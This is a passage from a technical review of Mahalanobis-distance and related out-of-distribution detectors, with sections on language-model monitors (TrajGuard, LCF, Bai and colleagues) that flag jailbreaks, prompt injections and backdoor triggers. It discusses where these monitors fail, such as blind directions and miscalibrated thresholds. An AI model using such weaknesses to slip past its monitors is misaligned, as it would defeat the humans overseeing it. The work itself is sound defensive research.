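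If the Mahalanobis score uses information that a classifier ignores, it should combine well with ODIN, a detector based on the classifier's confidence. They tested this and found that the combination helped in most tests, but not all. On a DenseNet classifier trained on CIFAR-10, with house numbers as OOD, ODIN reached 95.5%, the single-Gaussian score 97.7% and the combination 99.4%. But on a ResNet trained on CIFAR-100, with the detectors tuned on house numbers and tested on a different OOD set, TinyImageNet, the combination reached only 70.0%, compared with 85.1% for the single-Gaussian score alone.

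Rippel, Mertens and Merhof varied the number of directions more systematically in *Modeling the Distribution of Normal Data in Pre-Trained Deep Features* (2020). They looked for defects in photographs of industrial products, using features from the image classifier EfficientNet-B4 and a covariance estimated with Ledoit–Wolf shrinkage. The table gives the AUROC in per cent, averaged over 15 product categories, for the best layer and for the sum of the scores from all nine layers.

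| Directions kept | Best layer | Sum of layers |
|---|---|---|
| All | 96.7 | 94.8 |
| Leading, holding 99% of the variance | 93.4 | 89.6 |
| Leading, holding 95% of the variance | 87.1 | 82.2 |
| Trailing, holding 1% of the variance | 96.1 | 95.6 |
| Trailing, holding 0.01% of the variance | 89.6 | 94.0 |

Dropping the last 1% of the variance lowered performance by 3 to 5 points, while keeping only that 1% barely lowered it. In the best layer, the last 0.01% of the variance lay in about 16 of 272 directions, and using only those directions detected more defects than using the leading directions that held 95% of the variance.

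The low-variance directions also produced more false alarms. On a smaller classifier, EfficientNet-B0, Rippel and colleagues set a threshold that should flag 4.6% of normal images if the Gaussian model were exact. It flagged 10.1% with the leading directions, 19.3% with all of them and 29.8% with the trailing ones. These figures come from fitting sets enlarged with altered copies of the images. Without the copies, a threshold meant to flag 0.3% of normal images flagged 99.8% of them. Sampling noise in the small eigenvalues would produce these errors, and it harms the threshold more than the ranking.

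A direction is more informative the more standard deviations OOD prompts lie from the mean along it. Low variance alone isn't enough, because the score magnifies ordinary variation along the direction as much as any anomaly. *MaRS* (2026) measured something close to this on medical images, dividing the average squared deviation of OOD images by the ID variance along each direction. The ratio was 1.64 times as large in the low-variance directions as in those that held the first 90% of the variance, though a noisy enough covariance estimate could cancel this advantage.

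*Latent Anomaly Knowledge Excavation* (2026) takes the opposite view for vision-language models. It argues that neurons with near-zero variance on normal data mostly reflect dormant concepts or background noise, and that anomalies show up in active, high-variance neurons. The two views conflict less than they seem to, because this one is about single neurons and the other is about combinations of neurons. In the two-dimensional example at the start, both coordinates had a variance of 1, but the direction in which one rises as the other falls had a variance of only 0.1. An anomaly along that low-variance direction would change the values of two active neurons.

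There is less evidence from language models. *Linear Probing Provides Robust and Efficient Detection of Machine-Generated Text* (2026) trained classifiers on a language model's activations to recognise machine-written text. Their scores with only the leading 100 components were within 0.017 of their scores with all dimensions, so the leading directions can contain plenty of information about unusual text. But these classifiers learned from labelled examples which of the 100 components to use, while a Mahalanobis detector weights them without labels. *The Geometry of Harmful Intent* (2026) uses a single leading component of safe prompts and detects harmful prompts by measuring the angle between that component and a new prompt's hidden state.

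Kamoi and Kobayashi's experiments also had more training data per dimension than most prompt detectors have. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, almost 100 for each of the 512 dimensions, so the small eigenvalues were fairly accurate. With one or two prompts per dimension, the directions with small eigenvalues could contain the same signal but be too noisy to use individually.

### Adding a scaled residual

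A compromise is to keep the leading directions with their own variances and treat everything outside them as one block. The residual is the part of the deviation that the k leading directions do not account for. Its squared length needs no further eigenvectors, because it equals

‖x − μ‖² − (y₁² + … + y_k²).

Some detectors use only this quantity, often called the reconstruction error. *Subspace Learning with Outlier Exposure for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) describes it as the energy of the feature vector outside the learned subspace. A residual alone detects the shift in the ten-dimensional example but misses every shift inside the leading directions.

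Probabilistic PCA gives a principled way to use both parts. *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection* (2020) describes its model as a low-dimensional Gaussian with equal, independent noise added in every dimension. The covariance then has k separate variances and a single variance σ² for all other directions, and the score is

y₁²/λ₁ + … + y_k²/λ_k + (squared length of the residual)/σ².

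The usual estimate of σ² is the average of the d − k discarded eigenvalues. Averaging thousands of noisy variances gives a fairly stable number, so the estimate works with few prompts. It assumes that the discarded directions have similar variances.

We can estimate the benefit for the power-law example in the section on shrinkage, with 5,000 prompts, 4,096 dimensions and a shift of Δ = 128 spread evenly over the whitened directions. If the leading sample directions span the same space as the leading true ones, the leading terms alone multiply the signal-to-noise ratio by

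√(k/d) × √(1 − k/n).

The left factor is the loss from dropping directions, and the right factor is the loss from sampling noise in the directions kept. A similar calculation applies to the score that includes the residual.

| k | Share of variance | AUROC, leading directions only | AUROC, with scaled residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 58% | 0.56 | 0.72 |
| 500 | 76% | 0.63 | 0.80 |
| 1,000 | 84% | 0.67 | 0.81 |
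| 2,000 | 92% | 0.70 | 0.78 |
| 2,500 | 94% | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| 4,096 | 100% | 0.66 | 0.66 |

Real sample directions are tilted away from the true ones, so the figures with the residual are probably a little too high. Those figures are also too close to the 0.79 from well-chosen shrinkage to show that either method is better. The gap between the last two columns is much larger. Without the residual, truncation recovers less than a third of the accuracy lost to sampling noise, even at the best k.

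Estimating σ² from the fitting prompts gives too small a value, because the leading directions fit those prompts better than they fit new ones. When k = n − 1, the fitting prompts have no residual, so the estimate is zero. It is safer to use held-out ID prompts and divide their average squared residual by d − k.

### Choosing k

The most common rule keeps enough directions to hold a fixed share of the variance. *SubspaceAD* (2026), an image detector that scores by the residual, sets k this way. The rule is easy to apply, but the number of directions it keeps can vary widely between models. *Functional Subspace, where language models can use vector algebra to solve problems* (2026) found that 30 components held from 40% to 90% of the variance in six open language models. The rule can also fail when a model has massive activations. In the Qwen3-8B example, one coordinate held 97% of the variance,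 so a 95% rule would keep only that coordinate.

The share of variance also has no direct connection to sampling noise. In the power-law example, capturing 95% of the variance takes about 2,630 directions with either 3,000 or 300,000 prompts.

Random matrix theory gives a cutoff that takes n into account. If all the remaining directions have the same variance σ², sampling noise spreads their eigenvalues up to about σ²(1 + √γ)², so the builder keeps only components whose eigenvalues exceed that limit. In 4,096 dimensions, the cutoff is 2.69σ² with 10,000 prompts and 9.14σ² with 1,000.

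A direction can have more variance than the noise and still fall below the cutoff. It stands out only if its true variance exceeds σ²(1 + √γ), the BBP threshold, named after Baik, Ben Arous and Péché. This is 1.64σ² with 10,000 prompts and 3.02σ² with 1,000. Even above the threshold, the estimated direction is inaccurate. With 10,000 prompts and a true variance of 3σ², only about three quarters of the sample eigenvector's squared length lies along the true direction.

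*EigenTrack* (2025) applies this theory to language models. It treats the Marchenko–Pastur law as the baseline for pure noise and eigenvalues above the BBP threshold as structure. It justifies the baseline by arguing that layer normalization and common training methods leave the dimensions only weakly correlated. That is hard to reconcile with the power-law spectra that Li and colleagues measured, which do not level off at a common noise variance. Without one, the cutoff depends heavily on the chosen noise level. In the power-law example with 5,000 prompts, using the average variance as the noise level would keep about 130 directions, while using the median would keep about 560.

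Held-out likelihood avoids choosing a noise level by hand. The builder fits the model for several values of k and picks the one that gives new ID prompts the highest probability, as for the shrinkage weight α. This requires the version with the residual. A truncated score describes only k dimensions, and likelihoods for different numbers of dimensions are not comparable. For probabilistic PCA, the builder minimises

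ln λ₁ + … + ln λ_k + (d − k) ln σ² + (average score of the held-out prompts).

In the power-law example, under the same assumption as in the table, this gives a k of about 1,000, which also maximizes AUROC. The agreement depends on the shift being spread evenly. If OOD prompts differ in only a few directions, no rule based on ID prompts alone can find the best k.

### Adjusting the covariance for each input

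Guo, Wang and colleagues (2025) use the residual space differently in *Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection via Dynamic Covariance Calibration*. They worry that outliers in the fitting data inflate the variance along some directions, which makes the detector less sensitive there. Their method adjusts the covariance for each new input. It divides each feature vector by its length, takes the part r of the new vector that lies in the low-variance directions, and replaces Σ with Σ − rrᵀ. It then measures the distance to the nearest class mean.

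Across four ImageNet classifiers and six OOD datasets, the method averaged 88.69% AUROC, compared with 83.62% for the standard Mahalanobis score. Most of the gain came from ResNet-50, where AUROC rose from 68.36% to 87.43%. On a vision transformer, both methods scored 94.27%. Dividing the features by their length may explain much of the ResNet-50 result, since a Mahalanobis baseline with normalized features reached 82.49% in the ablation study.

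When the same study removed the restriction to low-variance directions, AUROC fell to 81.88% on ResNet-50 but only to 94.24% on the transformer. Changing the number of low-variance directions made little difference over a wide range. Two DenseNet classifiers did best with around 250 directions.

Guo and colleagues explain the gain by saying that a smaller covariance makes the distance more sensitive. Their own formulas suggest a different explanation. Let h be the rest of the new vector, outside the low-variance directions, and let a = μ_c − h. With p = rᵀΣ⁻¹r, q = aᵀΣ⁻¹a and s = rᵀΣ⁻¹a, the squared score simplifies to

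q − 1 − (s − 1)²/(p − 1).

Subtracting rrᵀ raises the score only if p is less than 1. Guo and colleagues report that p is far above 1 in practice, so the subtraction lowers the score. Making r longer then has almost no effect, because s² and p grow in proportion. In the simplest case, with one mean at the origin and r confined to eigenvectors of Σ, s is zero and the score is almost exactly q − 1, which is the truncated Mahalanobis score minus a constant. The method may therefore work partly because its score barely depends on the length of the residual, which would make it closer to truncation than to a more sensitive full score.

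The method still inverts a full covariance matrix, so it needs just as many prompts. Guo and colleagues tested only image models and left language models to future work.

### TrajGuard: 64 components and shrinkage

*TrajGuard* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) combines truncation with shrinkage on language models. It monitors hidden states while the model writes its answer and looks for jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safety training. At each of eight layers, it averages the hidden states of the last three tokens and projects the average onto 64 principal components. It then computes the projected average's Mahalanobis distances to a set of benign instructions and to a set of malicious ones, adding a small ridge to each covariance. The risk score is the difference between the two distances.

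The fitting sets contain 8,000 benign and 10,000 malicious instructions. With 64 dimensions, that is at least 125 instructions per dimension, and sampling noise would reduce the signal-to-noise ratio by less than 1%. At the full 4,096 dimensions, with 8,000 independent prompts, it would reduce the ratio by about 30%. The projection therefore removes nearly all of the loss from sampling noise, leaving little for the ridge to correct.

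TrajGuard smooths the risk score over tokens and layers. If the score stays above a threshold for three steps in a row, the language model itself checks whether the answer is harmful. Over 12 kinds of attack, this reduced the average success rate from 52–75% to 2–10%, depending on the model. On Vicuna-7B, false alarms on harmless prompts rose by 1.0 percentage point with this check and by 18.4 without it. Liu and colleagues had set the threshold to keep false alarms to at most 0.5% on benign validation data, but the test included safe questions on sensitive subjects, which may look more like the malicious set.

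The experiments varied the smoothing window and the number of steps needed for an alarm, but not the number of components, so we can't tell whether 64 is a good choice or how much signal lies outside those directions. The malicious examples also make the task easier than OOD detection, because they show roughly what the detector has to find. Someone building a detector from familiar prompts alone has more reason to keep the residual.

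### What whitening does to sentence embeddings

Whitening became popular in language processing for a different purpose, comparing the meanings of two sentences. Su, Cao and colleagues whitened the sentence vectors of BERT, an early language model, and compared them by cosine similarity (*Whitening Sentence Representations for Better Semantics and Faster Retrieval*, 2021). On the STS-B benchmark, whitening raised the rank correlation with human similarity ratings from 59.0 to 71.3 (out of 100). Keeping only 256 of the 768 whitened dimensions gave 71.4. On another benchmark, SICK-R, whitening lowered the correlation from 63.8 to 60.6.

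Su and colleagues drop the low-variance directions because they are nearly constant and so do little to distinguish one ordinary sentence from another. These directions can be useful to a detector precisely because they are nearly constant.

The benefit varies a lot between models. *WhiteningBERT* (2021) reports average gains of 6 points for BERT-large and 28 for T5-large over seven similarity tasks. *Calibrating WEAT Against Anisotropy* (2026) found that whitening raised GPT-2's correlation on a word-similarity test from 0.263 to 0.620 but changed word2vec's results by at most 0.027. GPT-2's vectors were strongly anisotropic, while word2vec's were spread almost evenly in all directions. *Fusion Embedding* (2026) reports a similar pattern from standardizing each dimension of a larger language model's text embeddings. Retrieval improved by 11.5 points when the average cosine similarity was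 0.946, and by 3.3 points when a different input format had already lowered that average to 0.61–0.64.

Feng, Sheng and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Giants, Retrieval Weaklings*, studied why a few dominant directions impair retrieval in models that handle both text and images. Removing the directions that contributed most to similarity scores raised the share of searches on Qwen3-VL-8B that ranked the right caption first from 4.7% to 17.0%. Whitening, which reduces the influence of such directions without removing them, also improved retrieval.

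Classification gives the opposite result. Forooghi and colleagues trained classifiers on the original and whitened embeddings from eight models. Whitening lowered accuracy in every comparison but one, where accuracy rose by 0.1 points. Average accuracy over seven datasets fell from 79.5% to 76.3% for BERT, which has 768 dimensions, and from 81.5% to 66.2% for LLaMA, which has 4,096.

Sampling noise probably explains part of LLaMA's larger loss. Accuracy fell by 10 to 12 points on the four datasets with 8,500 to 10,700 texts, and by about 29 points on the two datasets closest in size to d = 4,096, which had 3,777 and 5,956 texts. A sample size close to d is the worst case for a detector that inverts the sample covariance. Accuracy fell by only 5 points on the smallest dataset, with 1,513 texts, but it started at just 72% and had less room to fall.

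None of these tests measured OOD detection. Whitening improved similarity scores because cosine similarity does not account for covariance, whereas the Mahalanobis score already does.

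## Diagonal covariance and relative distances

Shrinkage and truncation both start from the full sample covariance. A diagonal covariance avoids estimating most of it. It keeps the d variances and sets every correlation to zero, so at d = 4096 the builder estimates 4,096 numbers instead of 8.4 million. The score becomes

(x₁ − μ₁)²/s₁² + … + (x_d − μ_d)²/s_d²,

where sⱼ² is the sample variance of dimension j.

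A diagonal covariance estimates each dimension's variance separately, using all n prompts, so a small n causes far less error than it does for a full covariance. With 200 prompts, each variance has a relative standard error of about 10%. If the dimensions were uncorrelated and Gaussian, this error would lower the detector's signal-to-noise ratio by about 1%. By the √(1 − γ) formula, a full covariance would need about 206,000 prompts to keep the loss that small.

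### What the diagonal score misses

In the earlier example of two dimensions with variance 1 and correlation 0.9, the point (1, −1) has a full score of 20 and a diagonal score of 2. If the builder sets each threshold to flag 5% of ID prompts, the thresholds for Gaussian data are 6.0 for the full score and 7.4 for the diagonal score. The full score flags the point, since only about one ID prompt in 22,000 scores above 20. The diagonal score misses it, because about 32% of ID prompts score above 2. The diagonal score also wrongly flags the point (2, 2), where it is 8 and the full score is 4.2.

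Rotating the axes by 45 degrees, so that they lie along the two diagonals, leaves the prompts in place but makes their coordinates uncorrelated, with variances of 1.9 and 0.1. The diagonal score of the first point rises from 2 to 20. The full score is 20 on either set of axes, because an invertible linear transformation leaves it unchanged. The diagonal score is unaffected only by shifting or rescaling individual coordinates. Its invariance to rescaling does protect it from massive activations, since a coordinate with a huge variance still contributes only one of the 4,096 terms.

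The diagonal estimate therefore works best on axes along which the data are nearly uncorrelated. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (2025) uses the diagonal estimate only on the features of a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents each hidden state with a large set of features, only a few of which are active at once. For ordinary activations, the paper uses the full covariance or the top principal components. Rotating to all the eigenvectors of the sample covariance would make the fitting data exactly uncorrelated, but the diagonal score would then equal the full-covariance score and have the same sampling noise.

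Even weak correlations make the diagonal score much noisier in high dimensions because there are so many of them. For Gaussian ID prompts, the variance of the score is twice the sum of the squared entries of the correlation matrix. If the typical (root-mean-square) correlation is 0.1 at d = 4096, the standard deviation is 586, compared with 90 if the coordinates were uncorrelated. For a shift with Δ = 128 spread evenly over the whitened directions, AUROC would be about 0.56, compared with 0.84 when Σ is known. The full sample covariance from 5,000 prompts would give 0.66, which is better than the diagonal score unless the typical correlation is below about 0.03.

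The diagonal score gives more weight than the full score to directions that many dimensions share, so it would better detect a shift along those directions. That may be one reason the diagonal covariance came so close to shrinkage on the fine-tuned RoBERTa of Talur and colleagues.

*A Bayesian Nonparametric Perspective on Mahalanobis Distance for Out of Distribution Detection* (Linderman et al., 2025) also uses diagonal matrices because of sampling noise. It estimates a covariance matrix for each class from image features and pulls these matrices towards a shared one. The full matrices could still overfit, so the paper adds a diagonal version.

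### Diagonal distances across layers

*Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models* describes LCF, a detector that uses diagonal distances to amplify anomalies in low-variance dimensions. It learns from only 200 clean prompts and looks for jailbreaks, for prompt injections (instructions hidden in text that the model has to process) and for backdoors (trigger phrases that someone planted during fine-tuning). For each prompt, LCF does the following:

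1. At the last token, subtract each layer's hidden state from the next layer's.
2. Standardize every dimension of the difference using the clean prompts, and take the length of the result. This is the square root of a diagonal Mahalanobis score.
3. Standardize these lengths, so that all layers are on the same scale.
4. Treat the layers' scores as one short vector and compute its Mahalanobis distance, using a covariance with Ledoit–Wolf shrinkage.

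The covariance matrix in the last step has only 28 to 48 rows, depending on the model, so 200 prompts provide four to seven prompts per dimension. This is enough for LCF to estimate and use correlations between layers. It ignores correlations within a layer because it has too little data to estimate them.

LCF cut the average success rate of 14 backdoors from nearly 100% to 0.7% on Gemma-2-9B and 0.9% on Qwen2.5-7B. The rate was 9.4% on Llama-3-8B and 6.8% on Qwen2.5-14B, or 4.2% and 1.3% without the one backdoor on each model that the paper excludes as corrupted. LCF also caught 92% to 100% of jailbreaks that tell the model to play an unrestricted AI.

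Its threshold was meant to flag 10% of clean prompts, but in the backdoor tests it flagged an average of 12.5% to 15.7%, depending on the model. The paper attributes this to the small calibration set. The calibration procedure may also contribute. It leaves out one prompt at a time when refitting the small covariance between layers, but not when computing each dimension's mean and standard deviation, so the mean and standard deviation fit the calibration prompts slightly too well. For Gaussian data, this would make a new clean prompt score about 1% higher than a calibration prompt at every layer at once.

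An ablation replaced the combined score with the diagonal score of the third-from-last layer alone. Backdoor success rose from 0.9% to 14.2% on Qwen2.5-7B but fell from 0.7% to 0.1% on Gemma-2-9B. Combining layers therefore mainly protects against choosing the wrong layer. Both versions used diagonal distances, so the ablation doesn't measure how much LCF loses by ignoring correlations within a layer.

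### Subtracting a background distance

More prompts would not fix the full score's other weakness, that the random variation of many uninformative terms can hide the few that matter. Ren, Fort and colleagues (2021), in *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection*, proposed subtracting a second distance that contains the same uninformative terms. Their relative Mahalanobis distance is

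min over c of (x − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ_c) − (x − μ₀)ᵀ Σ₀⁻¹ (x − μ₀),

where Σ is the tied covariance, and μ₀ and Σ₀ are the mean and covariance of all the fitting prompts, ignoring their classes.

The relative distance is a likelihood ratio in log form, because the logarithm of a Gaussian density is a constant minus half the squared Mahalanobis distance. For any class c, the squared distance to the class minus the squared distance to the background is −2 log(p_c(x)/p₀(x)) plus a constant, where p_c and p₀ are the class and background Gaussians. A prompt therefore scores high if no class fits it much better than the background does.

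Ren and colleagues illustrate the effect with simulated data in 1,024 independent dimensions, each with a standard deviation of 0.25. Along the first dimension, the two familiar classes are centred at −1 and 1, and the OOD points at −3 and 3. All points have the same distribution in the other 1,023 dimensions. With 10,000 fitting points per class, the plain score had an AUROC of 83.13% and the relative score had an AUROC of 100%.

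An OOD point lies eight standard deviations from the nearest class. This adds 64 to the plain score, which has a standard deviation of 45. In the relative score, the 1,023 shared dimensions cancel, leaving an average of about 56 for OOD points and 0 for familiar ones. Sampling noise contributes almost nothing to the plain score's weakness, because that score would reach only about 83% even with the true covariance.

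The cancellation has a price. Σ₀ differs from Σ only by the covariance of the C class means. Expanding Σ₀⁻¹ with the Sherman–Morrison–Woodbury formula shows that the relative score depends on x only through the numbers

(μ_c − μ₀)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ₀),

one for each class, of which at most C − 1 are independent. A Fisher discriminant uses the same numbers. For CLINC150 and a model with 768 dimensions, that leaves 149 directions. If a prompt is strange only in the other 619, its relative score is the same as an ordinary prompt's. With a single class, the two distances are identical and every prompt scores zero, so a builder without labels needs a different background.

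On CLINC150, using BERT's hidden states before fine-tuning, the relative score raised AUROC to 91.98% from the plain score's 75.48%. The dataset has about 20 training utterances per dimension, so sampling noise can't explain much of that gap. After fine-tuning on the intents, the plain score reached 97.92% and the relative score 97.62%. Ren and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning had removed most of the uninformative variation.

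They also compared the relative score with truncation on a near-OOD image task, CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10. The OOD images stood out only in the 120 highest-variance directions. Truncation peaked at 79.72% with 76 directions, but they could find that number only by checking the OOD images. The relative score reached 81.08% with nothing to tune. Kamoi and Kobayashi had found the signal in the low-variance directions when they tested on house numbers, which are far-OOD, so no single rule about which directions to keep would suit both tasks.

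Linderman and colleagues also justify the relative score using a Bayesian mixture model that allows for classes not yet seen. The model gives the odds that a new point belongs to a known class. When the classes share a covariance, have many examples each and lie far apart, the logarithm of those odds is approximately a constant minus half the relative score, with an error of at most about log C.

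### General text as the background

Summarisation and translation have no classes, so in 2022 Ren and colleagues took the background from general web text. For a summarisation model fine-tuned on BBC articles, they fitted one Gaussian to 10,000 of those articles and another to 10,000 web documents. For a translation model with 512 dimensions, they used 100,000 sentence pairs for each Gaussian. They averaged the last encoder layer's hidden states over the input text. They also trained a logistic regression to tell the two fitting sets apart and used its output as a third score. The table gives AUROCs.

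| Task and OOD text | Plain | Relative | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarisation: CNN and Daily Mail | 0.651 | 0.828 | 0.997 |
| Summarisation: 38 news publishers | 0.799 | 0.930 | 0.959 |
| Summarisation: Reddit stories | 0.974 | 0.998 | 1.000 |
| Translation: news, 2014 | 0.534 | 0.798 | 0.864 |
| Translation: Reddit comments | 0.668 | 0.943 | 0.963 |
| Translation: legal text | 0.511 | 0.389 | 0.485 |

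The relative score helped most where the plain score was weak. But for CNN and Daily Mail articles, the choice of hidden states mattered more than the relative score did. Averaging the decoder's hidden states over the generated summary raised the plain score's AUROC from 0.651 to 0.944, and the relative score added only another 0.014.

Using a background model can make the detector rank unfamiliar text as more familiar than familiar text. This happened with legal text, which usually had a lower relative score than the familiar text. Using web sentences from a different collection as the background lowered the AUROC for legal text further, to 0.269, but changed most other results little. Ren and colleagues point out that the legal text shared more individual words with the training data than any other test set did. The model also translated the legal text well, so accepting it did little harm.

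Logistic regression and the relative score are closely related. If the two Gaussians had the same covariance, the quadratic terms in the relative score would cancel and leave a linear function of x, which is what logistic regression fits. The regression separated familiar from unfamiliar text better overall, but it gave news from other publishers much the same scores as Reddit stories. The relative score placed that news between the familiar text and the Reddit stories, which is more useful for deciding when to let the model answer.

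Ren and colleagues tested this use by asking people to rate 400 summaries, 100 from each of four datasets. They measured how well each score agreed with the ratings using Kendall's τ, a rank correlation that runs from −1 to 1. Over all the summaries, τ was 0.300 for perplexity, which measures how improbable the output is under the model. It was 0.385 for the relative score of the output and 0.415 for the sum of the two scores' percentile ranks. When they discarded the summaries that each score ranked worst, the combined score gave the highest average quality among those remaining at almost every rejection rate.

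Subtraction contributed almost nothing here, since the plain score of the output reached 0.384. It mattered more for translation, where the plain score of the input had a τ of 0.007 with an automatic quality measure and the relative score had 0.195. Among BBC articles alone, the relative score of the output had a τ of only 0.053, because it predicts quality mostly through differences between datasets.

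### Full distance minus diagonal distance

Bai and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic found a way to subtract a background without either classes or extra text. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), they wanted to reject harmful requests using only examples of helpful conversations. They fitted a mean and a full covariance to one layer's activations on the helpfulness data, kept the diagonal of that covariance as a second estimate, and scored each new prompt by

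(x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ) − (x − μ)ᵀ Σ_diag⁻¹ (x − μ).

The OOD prompts came from conversations in which paid workers had tried to make the model say something harmful. Bai and colleagues tested seven models with 13 million to 52 billion parameters and repeated each test on three random splits of the data. Detection improved with model size, and the best AUROC was about 0.85, in the middle layers of the largest model. The difference score outperformed the plain Mahalanobis score at every layer of every model.

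They also tried giving the detector ten harmful prompts. They trained a linear classifier on the activations, copying the ten prompts until they matched the helpful ones in number. It reached 0.94 on the 52-billion-parameter model. On the 13-million-parameter model it reached 0.86, about the same as the largest model's best result without examples. Even a few examples of the target help more than a better distance, though the distance isn't tied to one kind of unwanted prompt.

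Bai and colleagues do not state how many prompts they used for fitting. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021), which describes the same models, sets d at 128 times the number of layers, so the largest model, with 64 layers, has 8,192 dimensions. The main dataset had 96,000 helpfulness comparisons, at about four per conversation. Fitting on all of it would give about 24,000 prompts if they took one per conversation, or 96,000 if they took one per comparison. By the √(1 − γ) formula, sampling noise would have reduced the signal-to-noise ratio by 19% in the first case and 4% in the second.

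The smallest model has four layers and therefore 512 dimensions, so its sampling noise must have been small. The difference score still performed better, which suggests that its advantage came from something else.

One possible explanation is variation in the length of the activations. Moving a prompt 10% further from the mean raises both squared distances by 21%. Both average d for familiar prompts, so the two increases are similar in size, and subtracting one distance from the other cancels most of the change. The plain score uses only one distance, so it keeps the full increase.

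The difference score can also miss outliers that lie along high-variance directions. After standardizing each coordinate, a direction with variance λ gets a weight of 1/λ in the full score and 1 in the diagonal score, so its net weight is 1/λ − 1, which is negative for every direction with above-average variance. In the two-dimensional example, the point (1, −1) correctly gets a high score of 18. But (5, 5), which is five standard deviations out in both coordinates and has a full score of 26.3, gets −23.7, lower than the mean's score of 0. A shift spread evenly over the whitened directions would on average leave the score unchanged. The method therefore works only if OOD prompts differ mainly by breaking the usual correlations, as harmful requests apparently did.

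### Which errors subtraction cancels

The amount of sampling noise that subtraction removes depends on the data used to estimate the background covariance. The class-based version estimates both covariances from the same prompts, so errors in the shared directions are the same in both distances and cancel completely if the tied covariance is invertible. The remaining C − 1 numbers still depend on Σ⁻¹, and separation between groups along them shrinks by a factor of √(1 − γ), as it does for a Fisher discriminant.

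With separate background text, the errors in the two covariances are independent, so they add up instead of cancelling. If the true covariances agree in nearly all directions and each estimate uses n Gaussian prompts, the Marchenko–Pastur averages imply that the noise after subtraction is √(2γ) times that of the plain score. At d = 4096, this ratio is 0.40 with 50,000 prompts, 0.91 with 10,000 and 1.28 with 5,000. Subtraction therefore reduces noise only if n is more than twice d.

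General text is plentiful, so a builder can at least make the background estimate accurate. With 10,000 familiar prompts, an unlimited background sample lowers the factor from 0.91 to 0.71. With 5,000 familiar prompts, the factor is still 0.97 because the familiar covariance remains noisy.

Subtracting a diagonal distance removes very little of the estimation noise in the full distance, because the diagonal estimate has almost no noise. When the covariance is estimated from 5,000 prompts at d = 4096, new prompts from the familiar distribution average 22,700 on the full distance and about 4,100 on the diagonal one. The difference averages 18,600 instead of zero, and most of it still comes from the small eigenvalues of the sample covariance.

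A better covariance can therefore improve a relative score too. Guo and colleagues found that adjusting the covariance for each input improved both the relative and the plain score on near-OOD images. For prompts, the simplest equivalent is to shrink both covariances before subtracting the distances, choosing α for each on held-out text from its own source.

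## Cosine, nearest-neighbour and other scores that invert no covariance

Cosine and nearest-neighbour scores need no covariance matrix. They compare a new prompt with the stored fitting prompts, so they work with even one fitting prompt. They give every direction the same weight, however much the fitting prompts vary along it. On language models they often match the Mahalanobis score, but the best-known comparison used a weak version of that score, computed with a pseudo-inverse from fewer prompts than dimensions.

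### Two closely related scores

The cosine similarity of two hidden states x and z is

xᵀz / (‖x‖ ‖z‖),

which is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are perpendicular. Zhou, Liu and Chen (2021), in *Contrastive Out-of-Distribution Detection for Pretrained Transformers*, take the highest cosine similarity between a new text and any fitting text. The lower this maximum, the more unusual the text.

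Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, use distances instead. They divide every vector by its length, sort the fitting vectors by their Euclidean distance from the new one, and take the distance to the k-th nearest as the score. For vectors of length 1,

‖x − z‖² = 2 − 2 × (cosine similarity),

so with k = 1 the two methods rank all prompts identically. The cosine score is a nearest-neighbour score under another name.

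Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa-large on four classification datasets in turn and measured an average AUROC of 98.2% for cosine and 98.5% for the Mahalanobis score. On image models, the Mahalanobis score did much worse than nearest neighbours. Sun and colleagues measured 84.4% for nearest neighbours and 55.5% for Mahalanobis distance on a ResNet-50 classifier trained on ImageNet.

Sampling noise cannot explain that gap, because ImageNet has about 600 training images for each of the model's 2,048 dimensions. Sun and colleagues point out that the features fail a statistical test of normality. Length normalization may matter as much. Without it, the FPR of their nearest-neighbour score (the share of OOD images missed when accepting 95% of ID images) was 61 points higher, because ID vectors tended to be longer than OOD vectors and so lay further apart. Guo and colleagues found that normalization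 also greatly improves the Mahalanobis score on ResNet-50. Mahalanobis distance did better than nearest neighbours on a smaller classifier trained on CIFAR-10, scoring 97.8% to their 95.5% when the OOD images were house numbers.

The number of neighbours, k, controls how local the comparison is. Sun and colleagues used k = 50 for the 50,000 images of CIFAR-10 and k = 1,000 for ImageNet, roughly 0.1% of the images in both cases. With a thousand prompts, the same proportion would give k = 1. Averaging the distances to the k nearest neighbours worked about as well as using only the distance to the k-th.

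A related method, the local outlier factor, compares the density around a point with the density around its neighbours, so it accounts for some regions being more crowded than others. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* computes it on the activations of every layer. On the CIFAR-10 model, trained to place images of the same class close together, Sun and colleagues reported an AUROC of 93.5% for the local outlier factor and 97.9% for plain nearest neighbours.

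### How well the prompts fill the space

Nearest-neighbour scores don't assume a Gaussian distribution. In principle, they can follow clusters and curved shapes that a single covariance cannot, but only if the fitting prompts are dense enough for a familiar prompt to have a close neighbour.

A thousand prompts are very sparse in a high-dimensional space. Suppose the hidden states are Gaussian, with a variance of 1 in each of 4,096 dimensions. A new prompt of a familiar kind then lies about 90.5 from a typical fitting prompt and 87.7 from the nearest of a thousand, which is only 3% closer. With ten thousand prompts, the nearest neighbour is another 0.6% closer. If the data instead occupied ten directions, the same tenfold increase would typically bring the nearest neighbour about 21% closer.

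Sun and colleagues prove that thresholding the distance to the k-th nearest neighbour is equivalent to an optimal decision rule that uses an estimated density in place of the true one. The distance at which the rule rejects an input is proportional to the (d − 1)-th root of k/n. The theorem doesn't show that the density estimate is accurate. The high root suggests that it won't be when the data fill thousands of dimensions, because a tiny difference in distance then corresponds to an enormous difference in estimated density.

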